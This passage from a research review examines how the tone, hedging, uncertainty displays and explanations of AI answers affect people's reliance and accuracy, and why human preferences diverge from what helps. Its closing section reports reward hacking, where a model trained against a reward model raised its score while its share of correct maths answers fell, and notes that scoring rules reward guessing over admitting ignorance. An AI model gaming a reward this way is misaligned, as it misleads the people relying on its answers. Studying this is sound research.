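| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist styles were both more comforting than the default, but the friend style produced more agreement and the therapist style less. If someone writes that her sister ruined the wedding on purpose, answers in both styles might offer sympathy, with only the friend-style answer accepting her claim about the sister's intent. Accepting that claim changes the content of the answer, whereas offering sympathy is mostly presentation.

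Readers rated the three styles about equally helpful. Chi and colleagues showed each of 94 US adults one post and its three replies, unlabeled and in random order. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness ratings were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The raters also often missed endorsement when asked about it directly. By majority vote, they spotted 60% of the cases that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

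Equal ratings do not prove that the raters missed something important. The differences in endorsement were modest, and agreeing with someone who has been treated badly can be the right response. The 60% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only 30 cases and the trained annotators often disagreed with each other about endorsement. Still, the study shows that a developer relying on helpfulness ratings would not have seen that the friend and the therapist were telling people different things.

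The raters were also judging replies written to strangers, and nobody followed up with the people who wrote the posts. Chi and colleagues worry that endorsement could deepen a person's distress by confirming her worst interpretation of events. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Some chatbot trials measure how users feel afterwards. Chi and colleagues cite a 2017 randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people reported fewer symptoms of depression after two weeks. But a trial of a whole programme of therapy can't show how much its friendly tone contributed. Researchers could test tone separately by randomly giving distressed users a warm or plain version of the same advice and asking them a few weeks later how they are.

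## When does expressed confidence help people decide?

"It's on Tuesday" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's on Tuesday" give the same day, but a listener who hears the second knows it may be wrong and might check. Phrases like "I'm not sure, but" are called hedges. They improve people's decisions if they appear mainly on wrong answers and the listener has a better way to find the answer.

### Calibration and appropriate reliance

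An assistant is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Of the answers it calls 90% certain, about 90% should be correct. To measure this, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |average confidence in group b − share correct in group b|

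Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number.

Confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and says "80% sure" every time has a calibration error of zero, but users can't tell which answers to doubt. So researchers also measure discrimination, often with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

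The goal of advice is appropriate reliance, which means that people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice, and argues that underreliance gets less study but can do as much harm. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a study that measures only trust can't show that anyone decided better.

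### An invented example

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, getting 95% right on the 70 easier ones and 45% right on the 30 harder ones. Its user would get 60% right in both groups on her own. She follows every answer that sounds confident and ignores every hedged answer.

| How the assistant words its answers | Correct on the 70 | Correct on the 30 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confident | 66.5 | 13.5 | 80 |
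| All hedged | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Confident on the 70, hedged on the 30 | 66.5 | 18 | 84.5 |
| Hedged on 30 chosen at random | 59.15 | 14.85 | 74 |

She does best when the wording matches the assistant's accuracy. Without the hedges, she gets 4.5 fewer answers right because she follows the assistant on questions where she would do better alone. She gets 24.5 fewer right if the confident wording is removed, because she ignores good advice. Neutral wording on every answer doesn't solve the problem, because if she can't tell the answers apart and follows a share q of them, she gets 60 + 20q right, which is at most 80.

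The example makes several generous assumptions. Real users don't follow or ignore advice so mechanically, and questions that are hard for the assistant are often hard for the user too. The example also treats all mistakes as equally serious and leaves out the user's own effort.

The assumption about the user's own ability matters most. Hedging n answers changes the number she gets right by n × (u − a), where u is her accuracy alone and a is the assistant's accuracy on those answers. With u at 60% and a at 45%, hedging the 30 hard answers gives her 4.5 more correct answers. If u were only 40%, the same well-placed hedges would give her 1.5 fewer. An honest hedge can therefore make a decision worse if she responds by guessing. But if it prompts her to look up the answer or ask an expert, u is her accuracy after doing so, which may be much higher.

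### Hearing doubt without being able to use it

People respond to hedges, but that doesn't always improve their answers. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with 301 people and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). For multiple-choice questions, they took a model's confidence from the probability it gave each option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the written answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the model was right.

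People who saw the models' usual explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy and struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for people's estimates was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

The overestimation may be smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would guess too high. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because AUC depends on how people rank the answers, not on how high their estimates are overall.

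A second experiment varied both confidence and length. Answers came with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one, or none. People's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but the extra confidence didn't help them spot mistakes. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements of confidence, which had a median of nine words.

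The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the cases in which the stated certainty fit the model's probability. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant used an assistant whose wording was reliable throughout, so none could learn to trust its hedges. The benefit might be larger for people who could.

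However, although the matched wording improved people's judgement of the model, it did not improve their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model's mistakes, and chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. In the terms of the invented example, u was lower than a.

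Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model may sound surer than its own probabilities justify because training on people's choices favours detailed, convincing explanations, or because a model that has committed to an answer goes on to produce text that fits it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point to how developers test models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 45% chance of being right earns 0.45 points on average, so a model that always guesses tends to score higher than one that sometimes admits ignorance.

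### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The best-known evidence that hedges can improve decisions comes from Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The team had adapted these from Microsoft Copilot's answers from July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

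The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first saw AI answers without hedges. The second saw half of the answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the third saw half with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
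|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges clearly improved decisions, by about 9 percentage points, but the 4-point gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Because the information was otherwise identical, this is unusually clean evidence that a few words of doubt can change people's decisions.

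The gain is surprising because Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges contained no information about which ones were wrong. Random hedges do harm in the invented example, but they helped here because the AI was right only half the time, while people without it were right about three quarters of the time. Almost anything that made people rely on the AI less would probably have helped.

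First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of the whole system, not only of the hedged answers. People who saw them were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. Those who saw hedges were also less willing to use the system in future. This wariness was useful with an AI that did no better than chance, but it could lead people to reject good advice from an assistant that is usually right.

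The two hedged groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works and "It's not clear" doesn't. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance.

The two wordings may still lead people to explain the doubt differently. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of people who saw first-person hedges mentioned its limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. People in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information, and someone who thinks nobody knows the answer has less reason to look elsewhere.

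### Hedges in the wrong places

A real assistant has to decide which answers to hedge, and it will sometimes choose badly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares perfectly placed hedges with a more realistic version. In the perfect version, the researchers hedged only the AI's wrong contributions to a shared task. People accepted 34% of those contributions, down from 59% without hedging. Their acceptance of correct contributions changed little, from 79% to 74%.

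In the realistic version, the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and 69% of them fell on mistakes. The results were:

| Contribution | Accepted without hedging | Accepted with the AI's own hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, but hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, but not hedged | 56% | 62% |

None of the differences in the realistic version is statistically clear, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern still makes sense, because a misplaced hedge can lead people to reject a correct answer, and once an assistant hedges some answers, people may take the absence of a hedge as reassurance. The study measured what people accepted, so it doesn't show how much either version improved the final task results.

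### How readers interpret confidence

The weight people give a hedge can also depend on its language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

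When a reply opened with strong confidence, people relied on it 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers often hedge out of habit, and the models also hedged more in Japanese. But the bilingual participants gave hedges less weight in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not protect them. A developer who adjusts a model's wording to suit English readers could therefore mislead Japanese readers.

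Rathi and colleagues multiplied these figures by how often the models were wrong when they sounded sure. For GPT-4o, this gives 66.3% × 11.3% ≈ 7.5% in English and 78.9% × 14.9% ≈ 11.7% in Japanese. They call the result the risk of overreliance. It is an estimate, not a count of mistakes people made. The error rates come from a different set of questions, and multiplying the two assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. Participants never saw the answers, so they couldn't notice when one looked wrong. The study shows that wording changes people's willingness to rely on a model, but it doesn't test whether they decide well.

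The paper also notes that people tend to rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is Tarawa", even more than on emphatic ones. So if a developer removes both "I think" and "definitely" from a model's answers, readers will probably treat all the answers as confident, which in the invented example gives 80 correct answers instead of 84.5.

But sounding more certain doesn't always make an answer more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues asked 304 people to rate how strongly they believed factual claims and opinions, before and after reading an AI response. The researchers varied the response's level of detail and its confidence (low, medium or high). Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident ones also moved people towards the AI's view, but were less likely to make them switch sides. Perhaps a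 measured tone seems more credible to someone who already disagrees.

The detailed responses contained extra facts, statistics and citations, so part of their effect came from content. The effect of confidence is closer to pure presentation, but Wu and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's view, which is good only when the AI is right. They did not measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

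Some participants moved away from the AI's view, often because they had misunderstood which side it took. This happened more with low-confidence responses, so a heavily hedged answer may leave readers unsure what it says as well as how far to trust it.

### Showing uncertainty word by word

An answer can contain several claims, and readers can't tell from a single "I'm not sure" which of them is doubtful. More precise displays of uncertainty should help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. Everyone saw the same answers. One group saw no display of uncertainty, and the others saw either a bar showing it for the whole answer, a diagram showing it for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker where the AI was less certain.

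None of the displays improved decisions. Accuracy was 65.7% with no display, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the bar, and these differences could all be chance. The displays did change how people behaved:

- Shaded words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%.
- The diagram reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share on which they searched the web from 34.2% to 24.7%.
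- The bar and the diagram both made people less confident in their own answers.

Surprisingly, marking an answer's doubtful words made people more willing to accept it, probably in part because the uncertainty estimates were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the kind of estimates that current methods produce, which often assign low uncertainty to wrong answers. When that happens, the mistake isn't marked and people get no warning of it.

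The shading could also mislead readers because it reflected the probability the model assigned to each word, which can be low even when the model has little uncertainty about the facts. The model may split its probability between "usually" and "often" in a true sentence, yet assign a high probability to a false dose. A reader who sees little red on the important words may conclude that the answer has been checked.

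The diagram may have worked differently, by replacing other checks. One participant saw no need to check anything because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Accuracy didn't clearly fall, so the checks people skipped may not have helped much on such difficult questions. Even so, a designer who hoped the diagram would encourage checking would have reduced it instead.

An earlier experiment on highlighting uncertain words had a more encouraging result. Bo, Wan and Anderson randomly assigned 400 people to different aids for logic puzzles and estimation tasks, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). The aids included a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports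 that the disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance. The other aids could reduce overreliance but also slowed people down. So highlighting doesn't always raise acceptance, and its effect probably depends on the task and on how good the uncertainty estimates are.

### Why acceptance can rise without better error detection

The earlier calculation for highlighted answers applies to any addition to a yes-or-no answer:

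Change in accuracy = p × R − (1 − p) × W

Here p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, R is the change in how often people accept its right answers, and W is the change in how often they accept its wrong ones. An addition to the answer helps people detect errors only if R is greater than W. If R and W are equal and positive, people just agree with the AI more often.

Shaded words raised acceptance of right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and of wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. Because half the answers were wrong, the two effects almost cancelled out.

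Explanations have a similar problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

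The last two columns below apply the formula to these results:

| Addition to the answer | Source | Change in acceptance of right answers | Change in acceptance of wrong answers | Change in accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Change in accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded words | Villavicencio and colleagues | +5.9 | +5.6 | +0.2 | +4.8 |
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | +11.0 | +4.6 | +3.2 | +9.4 |
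| Sources | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | +6.2 | −10.0 | +8.1 | +6.6 |

All figures are in percentage points. They suggest that when an assistant is right 90% of the time, almost anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average accuracy, even if it makes them worse at catching mistakes. Explanations would lead to higher average accuracy than sources, but people would also accept more wrong answers, which often does more harm than rejecting right ones. The 90% column is only a rough guide, because people might respond differently to an assistant they knew to be reliable.

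Explanations make people more likely to accept an answer, partly because judging an explanation takes effort and knowledge. Kim and colleagues argue that people who lack either rely on superficial signs such as fluency, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right. But people did notice some flaws. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 69.7% accepted the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. In one contradictory explanation, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. If an editor smoothed over that contradiction without correcting the answer, the text would read better, but readers would be more likely to accept the wrong answer.

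Sources help by adding content, since a link leads to information that the answer doesn't include. But 189 of the 308 participants clicked on no sources. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so more careful participants may account for some of that gap. The sources in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

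A more persuasive explanation doesn't seem to help either. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone, or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People's accuracy did not clearly differ between the four versions, nor did how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions.

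Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, and it made people slower to decide. About 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% for either persuasive version, but that difference could be chance. The explanations were not useful even though all four versions gave participants the facts they needed to judge each student or earner for themselves, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

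In a 2024 experiment with the same kind of task, Marusich and other colleagues found that people did make better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. The AI in that study was a conventional prediction program, not a language model, so the comparison is loose. A plausible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o could write a convincing case for any prediction, right or wrong, whereas a good uncertainty estimate is higher for predictions that are more likely to be wrong.

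## Can people tell which presentation helps them?

People often can't tell which presentation helps them. In several experiments, people preferred one version of a plan or lesson but did no better with it, and sometimes did worse. Readers of the long consent form described earlier felt well informed but got a third of the questions wrong. The gap between what people prefer and what helps them matters to developers who train language models on people's choices.

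### Two plans for every question

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test with language models. Participants used an interface called Planorama to answer questions by following a plan, a list of steps that guides the user without giving the answer. Language models wrote two plans for each of 150 mathematics questions and 150 trivia questions that required several facts. The 126 participants followed the 600 plans 4,388 times in total and made 5,584 comparisons between plans.

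In a typical round, a participant read a question and both plans, and chose the plan she thought would help her answer more accurately or quickly. The program then gave her one of the two at random, regardless of her choice. She saw the plan one step at a time, could use a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes.

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because anyone who had used the first would already know the answer. One plan might therefore have gone to abler people by chance. To adjust for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of each task together. Its central formula is

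P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when she uses that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. If γ is 1, someone whose skill equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and someone one point more skilled succeeds 73% of the time. A similar formula covers speed, with correct answers taking less time when skill exceeds difficulty. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the one with the lower β counts as more helpful.

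The researchers then checked how often various predictors picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most participants preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful to users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan a reward model scored higher (range for six models) | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
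| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

The agent in the last row is a program that followed the plans itself, using the same kinds of tools. None of the predictors reached 63%. The reward models agreed with people's preferences more often, in 53% to 67% of mathematics pairs and 60% to 66% of trivia pairs. This makes sense because developers train most of them on preferences.

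These figures probably understate how well people judge the plans, because only eight or nine people, on average, followed each one. Suppose one plan has a true success rate of 80% and another 70%, and nine people try each. Judged by accuracy alone, the better plan would come out ahead only about 68% of the time, counting ties as half, so even someone who always picked the better plan would often disagree with the measured result.

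Another of the study's findings avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on working out which plan in each pair was better. Participants were rarely more accurate or faster with the plan they had chosen than with the one they had rejected. The comparison is fair because the program assigned plans at random. This result also makes it unlikely that people know what suits them individually even when the majority is wrong.

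People might still have gained little from their choices because the two plans were often about equally good. Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair clearly beat the worse one. But they used the same results to decide which plan was better and to measure the gap, so they would have found a gap even if the plans were equally good.

### What people liked in a plan

Participants preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. For trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated more of the question's words. A few simple features like these explained 12% of the variation in people's preferences for mathematics and 14% for trivia. For GPT-4o and the reward models, the figures were 37% and 58%. The same features explained none of the variation in helpfulness for mathematics and about 5% for trivia.

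Balepur and colleagues conclude that shallow cues sway people without helping them. That fits a plan's overlap with the question, which did not clearly predict helpfulness. It fits brevity only in mathematics, where shorter plans were no more helpful. In trivia, shorter plans were more helpful, so people's preference for them served them well. The models preferred trivia plans with more steps, although plans with fewer steps helped more.

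On one mathematics question, most participants preferred the plan that led to fewer correct answers. The question asked how many three-point baskets a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point baskets per game. The preferred plan worked out totals for all 15 games before dividing, and only 30% of those who used it answered correctly. Everyone who used the other plan, which started by dividing the points by the number of games, answered correctly. Balepur and colleagues suspect that people chose the more familiar method.

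However, these two plans differ in content, because they tell the user to do different calculations. The researchers asked the models to vary the plans' strategy and level of detail as well as the number of steps. So the study is good evidence that what people approve of can differ from what helps them, but it can't show whether people would recognise the better of two wordings of the same plan.

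Participants also had to predict how useful a plan would be before trying it. Some flaws appeared only when someone followed the plan, such as a recommended search that led to an irrelevant page. People may judge an answer more accurately after acting on it.

### Why ease feels like understanding

Part of the explanation may be what psychologists call fluency, the ease with which a person processes something. *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)* (Oppenheimer, Diemand-Yauman and Vaughan, 2010) gives a blurry photograph, a whisper and a hard-to-pronounce foreign word as examples of things that lack fluency.

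People can't directly observe how much they have learned, so they rely on readily available cues, such as how easy the learning feels. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* cites a meta-analysis that found that the more effort people feel they are making, the less they tend to think they are learning (a correlation of −0.35).

Ease is often a sensible cue to how much people will learn. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, by Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, describes research in which people who read a less coherent text expected to remember less of it, and did. But ease misleads people when it comes from something that doesn't affect learning. The paper also describes research in which people expected to remember words better in a larger font, but didn't.

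Experience doesn't always correct people's mistakes about which presentation helps them. Students who study something several times in a row can easily recall it at that moment, while those who spread the same study over time find it harder to recall but remember more later. In one 2008 study, students tried both methods and learned more when they spread out their study, yet still believed that studying several times in a row had worked better.

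### Fluent and hesitant lecturers

By scripting a lecture, a researcher can change the delivery and little else. In a 2013 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, students watched one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which the same woman explained a scientific concept. She faced the camera and spoke smoothly in one, and hunched over her notes, stumbled and paused in the other. Students gave her an overall rating of 4.2 out of 5 for the smooth version and 1.5 for the hesitant one. Those who saw the smooth version expected to recall about twice as much as they actually recalled, while the others predicted their recall fairly accurately. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they learned.

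A one-minute video gives nobody time to get bored, so Carpenter and colleagues repeated the test with a 22-minute lecture on a statistical theory. This time students saw slides and heard the lecturer without seeing her. After the lecture they predicted their scores on a multiple-choice test, which they took immediately, ten minutes later or the next day:

| Time of test | Students | Predicted score, fluent | Actual score, fluent | Predicted score, hesitant | Actual score, hesitant |
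|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 70 | 62% | 66% | 62% | 65% |
| After 10 minutes | 102 | 44% | 56% | 48% | 62% |
| After one day | 91 | 63% | 60% | 57% | 52% |

All three groups rated the fluent lecturer as more organised, knowledgeable and effective, but none predicted clearly higher scores after hearing her. Most students said they had based their predictions on the material or on their own ability. Among the 33 in the last group who said they had relied on the lecturer, only those who heard the fluent version were overconfident. This subgroup is small, and the researchers selected it using the students' answers.

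The 8-point gain after one day is the only clear difference in learning. It could be a fluke, since it is one of three results and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Or students may forget a halting lecture faster. Those who heard the fluent version in that experiment felt they had learned more, and they may have been right. Some of the same researchers later concluded that fluency does not improve learning (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*).

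In each condition, students who predicted higher scores tended to get them, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.44, so they knew something about their own learning. But they could have made these predictions from knowing how good they were at tests, even if they couldn't tell which lecture would teach them more.

### Classes that feel worse and teach more

In the lecturer experiments, students overrated something that made little or no difference. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) found a case in which students felt they had learned more from the teaching that taught them less.

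In the experiment, 149 physics students at Harvard were randomly divided into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In each class, one group heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the example problems. The other group tried the same problems in small teams before the instructor gave the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Both groups received identical handouts and slides, which the test writer had not seen.

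Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a 12-question test after the team classes than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The average student in a team class outscored about 68% of those in the lecture, but rated her own learning lower than about 71% of them rated theirs.

Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students, and 15 said the team classes were disjointed compared with the lectures. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more. Once the researchers took that rating into account, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. This fits the idea that students mistake a smooth explanation for learning, but it is not strong proof, because each student gave both ratings at the same time and a good mood could raise both.

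The finding may not apply to more experienced learners. Students who knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised trial with a similar design in which medical students felt they learned more from active sessions than from lectures. They had already spent years as students and may have been better at judging what helped them.

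The experiment shows that students can feel they learn more from the method that teaches them less. It isn't evidence that a fluent explanation teaches less than a clumsy one, because team problem-solving changes what students do as well as how the instructor conveys information.

### Hard-to-read type

If easy material can give a false sense of learning, harder material might make people think more carefully. To test this, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 28 people 90 seconds to learn 21 facts about three invented alien species. One group read the facts in large black Arial, and the other in smaller grey Comic Sans or Bodoni. About 15 minutes later, the Arial group answered 72.8% of questions correctly, and the other group answered 86.5% correctly.

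The researchers then changed how the type looked in teaching materials at an Ohio high school. Among 222 pupils, those given the hard-to-read versions scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher on their ordinary tests. But the researchers assigned whole classes, not individual pupils, so a few strong classes could have produced much of the gap. The difference was about 1.55 standard deviations in one physics course and ranged from roughly zero to 0.47 in the other five courses.

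The result attracted wide interest because changing a font takes almost no effort, but it has not replicated well. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, point out that the original type was unusual as well as hard to read, so it might have caught people's attention because it was unusual. They found no effect on learning in any of their experiments.

Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018), in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, pooled 25 articles with 3,135 participants. Most of the studies made text harder to read, though some varied a lecturer's speech instead. The effects of the harder versions, in standard deviations, were:

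| Measure | Effect of harder-to-process material |
|---|---|
| Recall | −0.01 |
| Applying the material to new problems | +0.03 |
| How much people thought they had learned | −0.43 |
| Time spent learning | +0.52 |

People thought they had learned less from the harder material, but on average they had learned just as much.

*Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect* (2026) notes that other researchers have questioned the methods of this meta-analysis. But the paper's two new experiments, with 76 and 74 students, also found no general benefit from hard-to-read type. It improved learning only when the material was simple, perhaps because students then had attention to spare.

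Sans Forgetica, a typeface with gaps in its letters that its designers meant to improve memory, has a similar record. *Distinctive Sans Forgetica font does not benefit memory accuracy* (Huff, Maxwell and Mitchell, 2022) found no effect on memory for word lists in four experiments with nearly 300 people. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* (Cui and Liu, 2022) found that people recognised words better after studying them in the typeface. But most attempts to show a benefit have failed, according to the review of earlier work in *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* (Geller, Gomez and colleagues, 2025).

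Geller and colleagues found that people recognised heavily blurred words better than clear ones in a surprise memory test. In earlier research the benefit tended to disappear when people expected a test, as students usually do. A writer who wants readers to learn has little reason to make the text hard to read.

### Asking people for their reasons

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found that people can also be wrong about why they prefer something, so a developer may not get around these problems by asking them. They showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help them draft, collecting 750 choices. The emails varied in urgency, sender, how much effort they would take to write and whether they were routine.

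Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor on average. Yet urgency did not correlate with how often they chose an email, while effort had a correlation of about 0.6. The researchers correctly predicted people's choices 57.7% of the time using the importance people gave each factor, 58.9% weighting all four factors equally, and 61.3% using weights based on people's behaviour.

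Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. Participants ranked effort only just behind urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06, and prediction improved by less than 4 points. The study also concerns when people want help, not which answer serves them best. Still, it suggests that someone who says she chose an answer because it was clear may not know whether that was the reason.

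### What approval can't establish

People's approval of a feature of an answer cannot show whether it helps them, makes no difference or does harm. In Planorama, people preferred plans with fewer steps for both kinds of question, but those plans were more helpful only for trivia. In the physics classes, students preferred the method that taught them less. Equal ratings don't show whether a feature helps, either. People rated replies to distressed Reddit users as about equally helpful even though some replies agreed with the user more than others.

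A feature that raises approval can also improve outcomes, so it is just as much of a mistake to assume that it is spurious. Shorter trivia plans won comparisons and were also associated with better results, so a developer who stopped a reward model from favouring them could have removed a useful signal. In Google's trial of plain wording, readers of the simplified biomedical articles became more confident and also understood more.

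The datasets of choices between answers that developers use to train and compare models can't show whether people can tell which presentation helps them. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) analysed three such datasets in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, using pairs of answers with similar meanings. Friendlier answers were more likely to win in one dataset but had no clear advantage in the other two. Chevi and colleagues leave open whether the styles people prefer lead to good outcomes, so a developer who treated friendliness as either a flaw or a benefit on this evidence would be guessing.

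An experiment that measures outcomes could settle the question, but the result can depend on which outcome it measures. In the meta-analysis, readers of clear type learned the same amount in less time, which is a benefit. Someone who measured only recall would miss it and conclude that clear type makes readers feel better without helping them.

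## How do alignment methods remove the effects of presentation, and what do they assume?

Developers train language models to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, so the language model learns the faults in the scoring. One common fault is that long or heavily formatted answers score well even when they are wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct sentence and 4.47 to one that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The third sentence, which made the same error but ended with a vague clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

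Small differences like this matter because training pushes a language model towards whatever raises the score. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained two versions of Google's Gemma 2, each on the choices of a different small reward model. Answers grew 16% longer in one version and 22% in the other, and both versions used more bold type.

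Longer answers aren't necessarily worse, so this alone doesn't prove harm. The harm can be clear in mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. Yang and colleagues trained a language model against several reward models, and with one of them the share of correct final answers fell from 66.9% to 48.0%, but the scores did not reflect this drop. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets better at earning the score without getting better at the task. Length may have contributed, although these reward models tended to favour shorter answers.

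### What RewardBench and RM-Bench measure

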